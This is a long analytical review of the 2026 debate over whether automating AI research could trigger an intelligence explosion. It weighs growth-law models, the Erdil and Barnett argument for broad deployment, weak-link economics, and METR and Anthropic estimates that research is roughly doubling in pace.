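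In mathematics and coding, models already learn by making many attempts at a problem and training on the results after a program checks which attempts succeeded. AI research has some of the same advantages, since an agent can change a training program, run it and see whether the new model is better. According to Chan and colleagues, fields such as biology may have to rely on feedback that is slower, noisier or more expensive. An AI system could write a million practice problems about treating patients, but it would need a way to check which answers were right.

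A reader commenting on the Epoch AI review argued that by the time AI automates research, companies will probably have spent tens of billions of dollars on practice environments for every kind of office work, so people would already have made the easy gains. That would lower r at the start of an explosion, though by how much depends on how many useful environments are left to build.

### Narrow and broad capabilities

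Cunningham and colleagues build this unevenness into their model by separating **narrow capabilities**, which help to improve AI software, from **broad capabilities**, which matter for the wider economy. Only the narrow ones feed back into research, so software progress can accelerate no matter how little broad capabilities improve.

For broad capabilities to accelerate as well, software gains have to keep carrying over to them. Call the **pass-through** the percentage by which broad capability rises when software improves by 1 percent. Broad capability then grows at the rate of software growth multiplied by the pass-through. If software's growth rate is proportional to A^(λ−β), as in the growth law, and the pass-through changes in proportion to A^s, broad capability accelerates only when

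λ − β + s > 0

For software, the only condition is that λ − β is above zero. The extra term s, which Cunningham and colleagues call a superelasticity, is negative if each improvement in software helps other work less than the one before.

The table uses Chan and colleagues' values (λ − β = 0.39) and two illustrative rates of decline in the pass-through. All speeds are relative to the starting speed.

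| Software quality | Speed of software progress | Speed of broad progress if pass-through falls 13 percent per doubling | Speed of broad progress if it falls 29 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting level | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 8 times better | 2.3 | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| 64 times better | 5.1 | 2.2 | 0.6 |
| 512 times better | 11 | 3.3 | 0.5 |

In the last column, software progress becomes eleven times as fast while broad progress slows by half. If the pass-through starts at 1, software improves 512-fold but broad capability improves only about sevenfold.

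Cunningham and colleagues imagine such an outcome, in which AI solves long-standing problems in mathematics and makes breakthroughs in computational chemistry that lead to new materials, while messier fields advance slowly. A company might then have a system that proves theorems no mathematician can prove and designs its own successor, but is little better than last year's model at running a clinical trial.

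Their best guess is that s is close to zero, because scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen along a nearly straight line as training compute grew by many factors of ten. This is weak evidence about broad capabilities because the index combines benchmarks, and the straight line may partly result from people continuing to supply data for whatever the tests measure.

Cunningham and colleagues also describe how a narrow acceleration could become a broad one. While trying to raise benchmark scores, an AI system might discover a method that learns from very few examples and keeps learning while in use. Reed's argument holds only if no such fast learner emerges. But Cunningham and colleagues think research agents may be better at concrete, measurable improvements than at breakthroughs of this kind, in which case the loop would keep producing narrow gains.

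### What has carried over in 2026

In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (April 2026), Greenblatt described a widening gap between AI performance on easily checked software tasks and on other software work. He estimates that the time horizon of AI systems on easily checked programming tasks is about 20 times as long as on METR's tests, when he had expected it to be about 4 times as long. On randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies, the horizon is shorter than on METR's tests by a factor of 2 or 3, but this gap doesn't seem to be growing quickly. Performance on ordinary tasks has therefore probably improved at about the same rate as performance on METR's tests.

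This fits Reed's view that models get good at what they practise, but there is another explanation. A commenter on *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* argued that the longest of these tasks are also easy to split into small pieces and hand to many workers who know little about the whole. A month-long project of this kind may really be many short ones. If so, the gap partly reflects how easily the work can be split, and more training wouldn't produce equally impressive results on projects that are harder to split.

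A similar split appears in research. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* notes that recent models can translate Bun, a large programming tool, into another language in a week, but often produce poor work when carrying out original research from start to finish. It also cautions that a task may look impossible to check partly because of what current models happen to be good at.

The evidence on research judgement is mixed. Most models did little better than guessing at choosing between research proposals in the *TASTE* benchmark. In an Anthropic comparison cited by Cunningham and colleagues, Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers 64 percent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 percent for the Claude models of 2025. The results may differ because decisions within a project are easier than choosing the project, or because Anthropic's models have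 had more practice at them.

All of these results come from software and AI research, where companies have plenty of data and employ experts who can judge the work. Reed's prediction is mainly about fields where they have neither, such as drug development and military engineering. If skills spread unevenly even within computing, they are unlikely to spread easily to those fields, but none of these results measures whether they do.

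## Research automation or broad deployment: Erdil and Barnett's argument and its critics

A company whose AI systems were good at many kinds of work would have to choose what to use them for. The heads of the leading AI companies tend to talk about research. Dario Amodei of Anthropic emphasises biology and neuroscience, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thinks AI could cure all diseases, and Sam Altman of OpenAI expects AI's effect on scientific progress to surpass all its other effects.

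In the Epoch AI article that also contains the objection about scarce compute, Erdil and Barnett argue that most of AI's value will come from automating ordinary jobs, such as selling houses or looking after a company's computers. They accept that automating all research and development would be very valuable, probably adding at least a few percentage points to annual economic growth, but they think automating everything else would be worth much more.

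Erdil and Barnett argue that research and development has historically explained only about a fifth of the growth in American labour productivity. They add that research takes much more than reasoning, since researchers also have to perceive what is happening around them, use equipment and keep a long project on track. By the time AI can do all of that, it should be able to do most other jobs too, and employers pay far more in total for those. Erdil and Barnett don't treat AI research as an exception on the grounds that it improves the AI itself, because they expect the shortage of experiments to stop that loop early.

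### Where past growth came from

American labour productivity, or output per hour of work, grew by about 1.9 percent a year between 1988 and 2022. About half of this growth came from capital deepening, meaning that each worker had more machines, buildings and software. Another 0.8 percentage points came from total factor productivity, the growth that remains after economists account for extra labour and capital.

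The US Bureau of Labor Statistics attributes 0.2 points to research funded by private companies. Public research is only about a quarter of research spending, but it benefits other people more than private research does. Erdil and Barnett use a 2023 estimate by Fieldhouse and Mertens that credits public research with a quarter of the growth in total factor productivity, or another 0.2 points.

| Source of growth | Points per year | Share of the total |
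|---|---|---|
| Private research and development | 0.2 | 11% |
| Public research and development | 0.2 | 11% |
| Better management, learning on the job, spread of knowledge and similar | 0.4 | 21% |
| Capital deepening | about 0.95 | 50% |
| Remainder | about 0.15 | 8% |
| Labour productivity | 1.9 | 100% |

The two research rows add up to 0.4 points, or about 21 percent of the total.

This doesn't show how much growth there would have been without research. Companies bought computers because somebody had invented them, and those purchases appear in the table as capital deepening. Without research, part of the growth in that row probably wouldn't have happened either.

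Erdil and Barnett also compare their result with spending. Capital deepening contributed about five times as much growth as private research, and the United States spends about five times as much on capital ($5 trillion a year) as on private research ($1 trillion). But they say that most of the benefits of research go to people other than the company that paid for it. Companies would then spend less on research than it is worth to society, so the match between the two ratios is weak support for their result.

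Their other comparison uses elasticities, the percentage by which output rises when an input rises by 1 percent. They put the elasticity at about 0.6 for labour and about 0.12 for research. Even if research caused all growth in total factor productivity, which they doubt, the estimates of Bloom and his co-authors would imply an elasticity for research of only about 0.3. The table shows what these elasticities imply for total output if the other inputs stay the same.

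| Increase in the input | Labour in general (0.6) | Research (0.12) | Research, higher estimate (0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.5 times | 1.1 times | 1.2 times |
| 10 times | 4 times | 1.3 times | 2 times |
| 100 times | 16 times | 1.7 times | 4 times |

Each row compares equal percentage increases, which need very different numbers of AI workers. By Erdil and Barnett's figures, the economy spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour. A group of AI workers that increased the general workforce by 1 percent could therefore increase the research workforce by 20 percent. With the elasticities above, output would eventually rise by 0.6 percent if the group did general work and by about 2.2 percent if it did research.

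The 2.2 percent is too high, both because part of the research budget goes on equipment and because the gain would take years to arrive. Halving the elasticity to allow for equipment still gives 1.1 percent. Research's advantage shrinks as more AI workers join it. If we take the figures at face value, research would be the best use for AI workers until its workforce had roughly quadrupled, and after that about five in six new AI workers should do something else. So Erdil and Barnett's own numbers support their claim that most of the value lies outside research, but also suggest that society would gain most by sending the first AI workers into research.

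### What a researcher has to do

To show that research is hard to automate, Erdil and Barnett went through 14 tasks that an American government survey lists for medical scientists. They judged that only six needed only abstract reasoning, such as writing articles and applying for grants. Just one of the five most important tasks was among those six. The others included handling toxic materials safely and preparing tissue samples. They then had GPT-4.5 sort the tasks of 12 research occupations and got similar results, with much of the work requiring physical presence or complicated computer use.

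Medical science is a poor guide to AI research, which involves no toxic materials or tissue samples. An AI researcher writes code, starts a training run and studies the results, all on a computer. Erdil and Barnett's point about physical work therefore applies to most science but hardly at all to the research that matters for a software-only intelligence explosion.

The rest of the argument is stronger. AI research still involves long projects, coordination with other people and decisions that are hard to check, and poor judgement remained a weakness of Claude Mythos Preview in 2026.

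It's less clear that a system able to do all AI research could also do most other jobs. It could probably learn a lot of office work, since AI research also requires planning, using software and recovering from mistakes. It wouldn't necessarily be able to stock shelves or care for a patient, and the data problem that Reed describes could limit it even in office jobs.

Critics also question Erdil and Barnett's point that past automation of research didn't speed up science much. These critics say AI coding tools had only just become good when the article appeared, and many organisations hadn't yet learned to use them. They also object that the article mostly treats a task as either automated or not, which leaves out what people and AI can do together. These are fair objections to the evidence from coding assistants, but they don't explain why decades of earlier research software had only a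 modest effect.

### Which work AI would take over first

The critics give two reasons to expect AI research to be among the first jobs automated. AI researchers earn very high salaries, so replacing them would be profitable even if the first capable systems were expensive to run. Intelligence also seems to be unusually valuable in research, because an exceptional researcher may produce far more than an average one.

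Mistakes also matter less in research than in a job like surgery. A researcher with one good idea in ten can still be useful to a laboratory, provided that someone can identify the good idea without expensive tests of all ten. Few rules require a human to do AI research, and AI companies already have experts in it and detailed records of their work. The companies can also choose to automate AI research first, which could make their own predictions come true.

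Another argument for automating research first is that a company that pays researchers to automate bookkeeping could pay them to automate research instead, and the resulting AI researchers could then automate bookkeeping and many other jobs. This argument works only if an automated researcher could be built soon. If it is ten years away and automated bookkeeping is one year away, the company will probably want the income from bookkeeping in the meantime.

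Erdil and Barnett suspected in 2025 that automating ordinary work would be more profitable for AI companies than automating research. They expected a series of disruptive waves of automation over several years or even decades before AI had its most dramatic effects on science or growth. The companies seem to have pursued both goals. OpenAI, for example, split its compute roughly equally between research and serving users.

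Companies may also not use AI for all the work it can do. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish between work that AI can do as well and as cheaply as people and work that it actually does, because regulation or slow adoption can keep people in their jobs. If AI became able to do research and accounting in the same month, an AI company could put it to work on its own research the next day, whereas thousands of accounting firms would need to buy it, check it and change how they work. So even if Erdil and Barnett are right that AI will gain the two abilities together, research could still be automated years before accounting.

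### A small share of value and a large change in capability

Some critics thought Erdil and Barnett were using the wrong measure of value, because a cure for cancer could be worth far more to humanity than it would add to economic output. One of the two replied that they claim only that automating research alone would raise output by much less than automating labour broadly. They accept that technological progress matters, but think it depends on infrastructure, tools and ordinary labour as well as on researchers.

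This makes the claim easier to defend but less relevant to an intelligence explosion. A company could automate its research, improve its software enormously within a year, and then earn nearly all of its income by selling AI accountants and programmers. Most of the value would come from broad deployment, as Erdil and Barnett expect, but the software explosion would already have happened.

The share of past growth due to research doesn't show how strongly AI research can feed back on itself. OpenAI spent about $5.7 billion on research compute and salaries in 2024, less than 1 percent of private research spending in the United States. The national average is weak evidence of the returns in such a small and unusual field. Erdil and Barnett's case against a software-only explosion therefore depends almost entirely on their claim that a shortage of experiments would limit progress.

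Economic value is also a poor measure of strategic importance. Governments might want AI to work first on chips, cyberattacks or weapons to increase national power, even if other uses would add more to consumption.

The critics point out that Erdil and Barnett considered only the software research loop. AI could also design better chips or help to manufacture more of them. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* gives rough odds that each loop could sustain acceleration by itself: 50 percent for software, 65 percent for chip technology and 80 percent for chip production. These are judgements, which the article explains only qualitatively. By these estimates, the two loops that need factories are more likely to sustain acceleration than the software loop.

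The loops outside software are also slower. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* estimates that they may take five to 20 years to have their effect, compared with a few months for software. Someone who thinks broad automation is the more likely route to very fast growth may therefore still worry more about software, because a software explosion would leave much less time to react.

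### How customers pay for progress

A company that sells AI can spend the income on chips and data, which help it build better AI and earn more income. Cunningham and colleagues add this economic feedback loop to their model of AI research. The number of chips can then grow, so the result isn't a software-only explosion, though it includes the same software loop.

In their model, progress accelerates when three terms add up to more than 1. In the notation of the growth law, with single letters in place of their elasticities, the condition is

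a·u/β + y·(t + d) + a·y·(e + k)/β > 1

Each letter except β is the percentage change that follows from a 1 percent change in something else:

| Letter | What changes by 1 percent | What responds |
|---|---|---|
| a | Software quality | AI capability |
| u | AI capability | Speed of software progress |
| y | AI capability | Economic output, or a company's revenue |
| t and d | Training compute (t) or data (d) | AI capability |
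| e and k | Experiment compute (e) or compute for running AI researchers (k) | Speed of software progress |

As before, β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. The term a·u/β represents the software loop. The term y·(t + d) represents the loop in which AI earns money that pays for larger training runs and more data. In the last term, the money pays for researchers' compute.

The formula assumes that 1 percent more output leads a company, or the whole economy, to add chips and data 1 percent faster. It also assumes that neither the software nor the purchase of training compute and data could sustain the acceleration by itself.

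The next table uses illustrative values: a = 1, u = 0.6, β = 1, t + d = 1 and e + k = 0.5. Only y, the effect of AI capability on output, changes from row to row.

| y | Software loop | Training compute and data | Research compute | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.75 |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.15 | 1.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.35 |

If y is 0.3, software alone has a strength of 0.6 and the economic loops together have 0.45. Neither reaches the threshold alone, but their sum, 1.05, is just above it. If Erdil and Barnett are right that software research would stall without more experiments, broad deployment could pay for those experiments.

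The right value of y depends on whose output it is. For the whole economy it must still be small, because AI produces only a small part of GDP. For one AI company it could be much larger, since a better model can attract customers quickly. Cunningham and colleagues say the loop is "self-evidently" already operating at the company level, and could speed up AI even without a large effect on GDP.

However, one company's experience may overstate what the whole industry can do. Some of its new customers come from competitors. Cunningham and colleagues also assume that its purchases have little effect on the price of chips. That may be true of one company, but if every AI company tries to double its chips at once, prices will rise until factories catch up.

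Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 estimate that the stock of AI chips has been growing 3.3-fold a year, doubling about every seven months. This is consistent with a strong economic loop but doesn't prove there is one, because companies can also buy chips with investors' money. Investors may be paying for income they expect rather than income deployment has already produced.

These growth rates also provide a rough test of Erdil and Barnett's prediction that progress would come mainly from more compute. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of 3.5-fold and tenfold a year for software progress across the whole process of building a model. Combined with 3.3-fold growth in chips, these estimates imply that software accounts for between half and two thirds of total growth, measured in doublings. This appears to count against the prediction, but the calculation overstates software's share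 because some of the software gains needed larger training runs and more experiments. Nobody has measured the size of that overstatement well.

### Loops that succeed only together

AI may also improve several technologies that help improve one another. Better software can help engineers design chips, and better chips let software researchers run more experiments. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models such links across a network of research fields, together with the economic loop.

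Suppose there are only two fields, software and chips, and a 1 percent improvement in either one speeds up research in that field by 0.7 percent and research in the other by 0.4 percent.

For a technology to keep growing at a steady percentage rate, research in its field has to speed up by 1 percent for every 1 percent that the technology improves. A 1 percent improvement in software alone speeds up software research by only 0.7 percent, so growth slows, and the same is true of chips. But when both technologies improve by 1 percent, each field gets another 0.4 percent from the other's improvement. Research in each then speeds up by 1.1 percent, and growth in both accelerates. If the effect of each field on the other were 0.2 percent instead, the total would be 0.9 percent and growth in both would slow.

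With more fields, economists put these numbers into a matrix and calculate its largest eigenvalue, which measures the combined strength of all the loops. Cunningham and colleagues explain that growth accelerates if this eigenvalue is above 1. A low r for software therefore rules out an acceleration that depends on software alone, but not an acceleration of AI progress in general.

In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, Davidson and colleagues assume full automation of software research and only 5 percent automation in other fields. Growth then becomes infinite within six years. The infinity shouldn't be taken literally, but the simulation shows that a small amount of automation elsewhere could matter a lot once AI does all software research.

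Automating software research matters more in this simulation than automating any other field, which fits the view that Erdil and Barnett attack. But the explosion also depends on growing output and on progress in other fields, as they would expect, and it takes years rather than months. Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks don't prevent the explosion if AI takes over new tasks fast enough.

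### Weak links

Christopher Tonetti and Charles Jones, whose growth law appears throughout this debate, expect AI to take over those tasks much more slowly. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), they describe production as a set of interdependent tasks, so the tasks that improve most slowly, which they call **weak links**, limit output.

Suppose AI becomes infinitely productive at some tasks and leaves the others as they are. If those tasks make up a share s of all costs, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, output is multiplied by

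[1 / (1 − s)]^(σ/(1 − σ))

Jones and Tonetti apply this formula to software, which they put at about 2 percent of GDP, and to all cognitive work, which they put at about a third. They prefer a σ of 0.5. The last row applies the same formula to an economy where AI has taken over almost everything.

| What AI does with infinite productivity | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software (2 percent) | 1.007 times | 1.02 times | 1.06 times |
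| All cognitive work (33 percent) | 1.14 times | 1.5 times | 3.4 times |
| Almost everything (95 percent) | 2.7 times | 20 times | 8,000 times |

With a σ of 0.5, infinitely good software would make the economy only 2 percent larger, and even infinitely good cognitive work would make it only 50 percent larger. If the second gain came over ten years, it would still add about 4 percentage points a year to growth.

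The formula leaves out any effect of better software on the other tasks, so the 2 percent illustrates the difference between economic value and AI capability. A company could make its AI vastly better at writing software with almost no immediate effect on GDP, and the AI could then help build systems that do other work.

Weak links can also slow research itself. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, shows that when machines get 1 percent better at the research tasks they already do, research immediately speeds up by 1 percent multiplied by their share of research spending. Suppose machines can do half of the tasks and σ is again 0.5. If they cost as much as people for the same work, they account for half of research spending, and a 1 percent improvement makes research 0.5 percent faster. Once they are 100 times as cost-effective, their share falls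 to 9 percent, and a further 1 percent improvement makes research 0.09 percent faster. Machines have to take over more research tasks to keep speeding research up.

Jones and Tonetti then simulate the future, with automation spreading through both production and research. In the January 2026 version of their work, growth accelerates for at least 75 years and reaches 5 percent a year or more in every scenario. But the acceleration is slow, with output only 4 percent higher in 2040 and 19 percent higher in 2060 than it would have been with steady growth. Over those 75 years, it makes little difference whether AI eventually does every task or people are always needed for 3 percent of them.

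Jones and Tonetti base these results on the past, treating AI as the latest stage of a long process of automation and choosing the model's numbers to fit American data since 1950. They estimate that if companies had automated no new tasks after 1950, total factor productivity in the private sector would not have grown. They therefore think automation is important but has always worked gradually, because every newly automated task leaves others that people still have to do.

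Jones and Tonetti acknowledge that their estimates have a weak foundation. They asked ChatGPT what share of tasks each industry had automated at different dates, and they warn that the numbers are likely to change. In January they put the gap between machine and human productivity growth at 5 percentage points a year or more, which they lowered to 3 or more in the March version.

Another assumption in the model, even more important for the intelligence explosion debate, is that researchers produce ideas with the same mix of inputs that companies use to produce ordinary goods. A single process therefore automates both, so research can't become fully automated while the rest of the economy lags behind. The slow acceleration in the model is evidence about gradual automation of the whole economy, but it can't show whether a software-only explosion would happen if AI automated research first.

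Other forecasts show how much depends on the assumed pace. Jones and Tonetti cite a 2024 estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI will add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over a decade. Aghion and Bunel questioned some of his choices and got 0.7 points. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), the blogger Bayesian Investor expects economic growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040. The blogger puts Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario, in which every kind of machine improves as fast as computer chips have, at 13 percent, and attributes the difference largely to how soon automation happens.

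Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes the wider disagreement largely to weak links, which economists take much more seriously than AI researchers and company heads do. But belief in weak links doesn't by itself imply slow growth. Erdil and Barnett also expect people to remain better than AI at some necessary tasks for a long time, yet they think broad automation could eventually make the economy grow at least ten times as fast as today. The table shows how both views can follow from the same formula. With a σ of 0.5, automating a third of the economy raises output by half, and automating 95 percent raises it twentyfold. The dispute is mostly about how long it would take to get from a third to 95 percent.

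Charles Jones (2026) similarly argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that growth won't accelerate much until AI has taken over the vast majority of weak links. He adds that weak links may bring some of the dangers sooner, because damage to one link can disable the whole chain. An AI that was superhuman only at software engineering might add little to GDP, but a criminal could use it to attack the financial system or a virology laboratory.

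## Whether the feedback is already strong enough: the calculations of September 2026

By 2026, AI was doing enough of the work at the leading companies for economists to try to measure the existing feedback loop. Cunningham and colleagues concluded from a rough calculation in September that AI progress was not yet accelerating by itself, though the feedback was getting stronger. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) added evidence that one company had roughly doubled its pace. Both findings can be right, because a company can also speed up by adding staff and chips.

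### The 15 percent threshold

Cunningham and colleagues multiply the strengths of three links in the loop. Progress accelerates by itself if the product is above 1:

return to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to efficiency > 1

Cunningham and colleagues assume that software efficiency triples each year, as in Ho's 2024 study, and that staff and experiment compute also triple. The return to research, r, is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of these inputs, so they get an r of ln(3)/ln(3), or 1.

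They measure capability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Across many models, the score rises by about 4.5 points whenever training compute doubles, or about 6.5 points whenever it grows by a factor of e (about 2.7). They assume that better software raises the score as much as an equal increase in compute.

They have almost no direct evidence for the middle factor, so they calculate how large it would have to be:

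1 / (1 × 6.5) ≈ 0.15

One more ECI point would therefore have to make research about 15 percent more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have had to raise Anthropic's research productivity by that much.

They then compare this threshold with recent experience. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with its coding agent, Claude Code. At that time, studies hadn't clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive at all. In April 2026, Anthropic staff surveyed for the Claude Mythos Preview system card reported a fourfold **uplift**, the factor by which AI raises a person's output. Spread over 16 points, this gives

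ln(4) / 16 ≈ 0.087

or about 9 percent per point. The product of the three factors is then 1 × 0.087 × 6.5, or 0.56, a little over half of what self-sustaining acceleration requires. To reach 1, the uplift over those 16 points would have had to be about 12-fold.

### How easily the verdict changes

The next table shows the effect of changing one or two inputs at a time. The last column is the product of the three factors, so a value above 1 means self-sustaining acceleration.

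| Change to the calculation | Gain needed per point | Gain achieved per point | Strength of the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 9% | 0.56 |
| Software improves tenfold a year | 7% | 9% | 1.2 |
| Software improves 1.5-fold a year | 42% | 9% | 0.21 |
| The whole uplift came with the last 8 points | 15% | 17% | 1.1 |
| The true uplift is twofold | 15% | 4% | 0.28 |
| Labour is only a third of research effort | 15% | 3% | 0.19 |
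| Better software raises capability half as much as more compute does | 31% | 9% | 0.28 |
| Software improves tenfold a year, and labour is a third of research effort | 7% | 3% | 0.39 |

The tenfold rate in the second row is Ho's best guess, which Cunningham and colleagues list among their sources. Replacing one published estimate with another is enough to reverse their conclusion. The fourth row also reverses it. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point has been rising, in which case an average over 16 points would understate the effect of the newest models.

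The corrections in the other direction are at least as plausible. Cunningham and colleagues call the fourfold uplift "very likely to be an overestimate", and technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times. The calculation also pairs the uplift from Mythos Preview with the score of a different model, Opus 4.8.

The correction for labour matters more. Research effort in this formula includes experiment compute, which AI doesn't multiply the way it multiplies an engineer's output. If labour has the one-third weight that Ho and Whitfill give it, a fourfold uplift raises total research effort by a factor of 4^(1/3), or about 1.6. The loop would then have to become about 5 times as strong to reach the threshold, or about 11 times as strong if the true uplift is twofold.

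Ramez Naam argued in September 2026 that the loop would have to become 5 to 10 times stronger before it could cause an explosion. These two corrections are enough to explain the difference between his figure and the estimate that the loop is already at 56 percent of the required strength. Much of the gap comes from disagreement over how much a more productive engineer speeds up research that also needs chips.

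Another problem is that people's reported gains don't come only from better models. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. An engineer who runs many more agents may get more done even if each agent is no better. A company with a fixed stock of chips couldn't keep expanding its agents' compute this way.

OpenAI's figure also affects r. Cunningham and colleagues left the growth in coding compute out of their estimate of research effort because they didn't know how much companies spend on it. Suppose coding compute is 5 percent of research spending and the company's total research compute triples each year. Research effort would then grow almost fivefold a year instead of threefold. If software still improved threefold, r would fall to 0.7 and the threshold would rise to 22 percent per point.

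Cunningham and colleagues also describe a way to estimate the middle factor without surveying engineers about their productivity. They multiply the share of research spending that goes on running AI researchers by the exponent of 0.15 to 0.3 that they use to compare better models with more copies. With an exponent of 0.3, a company would have to spend about half of its research budget on running AI researchers to reach the threshold, and with 0.15 even the entire budget wouldn't quite be enough. No company publishes this share, but the threshold looks further away by this method than by the survey.

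However, the calculation omits software that lets finished models run on less compute. In an appendix, Cunningham and colleagues show that such software creates a second feedback loop, whose strength adds to that of the first. If the first loop stayed at 0.56, a second loop of 0.44 would bring the total to the threshold of 1. They think the second loop is currently weak, because METR's agents gained little from larger budgets in the NanoGPT contest.

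Chan and his 21 co-authors, who include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic, also think AI hasn't reached the threshold. They say the gains from newer systems are "likely approaching" it. This is an important statement of expert opinion because of who wrote it, but it isn't independent evidence, since they cite a July version of the paper by Cunningham and colleagues for it.

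### What the companies measured

Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "led" 26 percent of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1 percent in February. Chan and colleagues describe "led" work as work that AI completes by itself with only high-level human supervision, and they date the start of the rise to March. Anthropic used its own models to classify the work, which makes the figure hard for outsiders to check.

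The share also doesn't measure acceleration. If Claude did 26 of every 100 units of work and people did the other 74 as before, the total work done would rise by a factor of 100/74, or 1.35. With labour at a third of research effort, that would speed up research by only about 10 percent. The gain would be smaller if Claude led mostly easy work, or extra work that nobody would otherwise have done. But the calculation leaves out Claude's help with the 74 units that people lead, which may be worth more.

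OpenAI announced in the same month that it had built an "automated research intern". It defined this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, with people still setting the priorities. But people had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks at which its agents succeeded. Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6 also fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced people can complete.

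Calculating acceleration from uplift requires an assumption about how much faster progress becomes when people get more done. Anthropic wrote that doubling its overall progress would take an uplift of about 40-fold, roughly ten times the one it observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this. It guesses that speeding up researchers' work about 5 times would be enough, and that AI Futures Project's model implies about 8 times. It also doubts that the staff were four times as productive.

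The table applies these three conversions to two reported uplifts, assuming that the pace of progress rises as a fixed power of uplift. The 12-fold figure comes from informal polls at Anthropic in October. According to The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, it is the average among staff who used the company's best unreleased model, and is double what staff had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

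| Uplift needed to double the pace | Pace with a fourfold uplift | Pace with a 12-fold uplift |
|---|---|---|
| 5 (Redwood Research) | 1.8 times | 2.9 times |
| 8 (AI Futures Project's model) | 1.6 times | 2.3 times |
| 40 (Anthropic) | 1.3 times | 1.6 times |

METR considered the polls very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and one person's productivity gain doesn't speed up the whole company by as much. A company whose staff sincerely feel 12 times as productive might be progressing less than twice as fast.

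Anthropic concluded in August that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version of the report, which METR read. Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below 2. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's main indicators. The public wording was accurate, but readers could easily have taken it to mean that the company was well short of a doubling.

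### High automation and a steady trend

Released models showed little sign of this. The best score on Epoch AI's index rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or about 16 points a year, compared with a trend of about 15 since 2024. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd thought AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not by enough for a large acceleration. He also noted that Epoch AI dates the current, faster trend to early 2024. That was about a year before Claude Code, so coding agents can't have started it.

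The rate of software progress can stay steady during rapid automation because ideas keep getting harder to find. If r is 1, research effort has to triple each year to keep software improving threefold a year. Companies used to get this growth in effort by hiring people and buying chips. If AI now supplies part of it, AI's share of the work can rise every month while progress continues at the same rate.

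If people still have to choose the experiments and interpret the results, more code and more agents may also leave them with a longer backlog of results. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but nobody claims that the company's research became eight times as fast.

A company's public models also lag behind its best internal ones. During an acceleration, the internal models would pull ahead first, and outsiders would see the improvement only when the company released them.

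### METR's estimate from inside Anthropic

Between August and October 2026, METR staff reviewed Anthropic's data on training, compute, staffing and unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. According to Lorica's (2026) summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its previous pace.

The main measurement comes from Anthropic's version of the ECI. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's finding that scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8). Anthropic had earlier published an estimate of 1.7. METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic hadn't released, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

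Lorica reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's two possible explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later gains, or the company may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. METR also warns that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow and that the index covers tasks that are easy to check.

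METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI, which would mean AI alone had made progress about 1.7 times as fast. The effect on software progress must have been larger than the effect on overall progress. If software and compute each used to contribute half of overall progress, and compute kept growing at its old rate, software progress would have had to become 2.8 times as fast for overall progress to become 1.9 times as fast.

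This is much stronger evidence of acceleration than the public trend, but it doesn't show that the loop has passed the threshold, because AI companies have also been adding staff and chips. METR also saw no clear evidence that a shortage of algorithms, data or compute, including compute for experiments, would block further progress in the next 12 months. This forecast is for a company that can keep buying chips. METR changed its view of the possible bottlenecks several times during the work and isn't confident in the conclusion.

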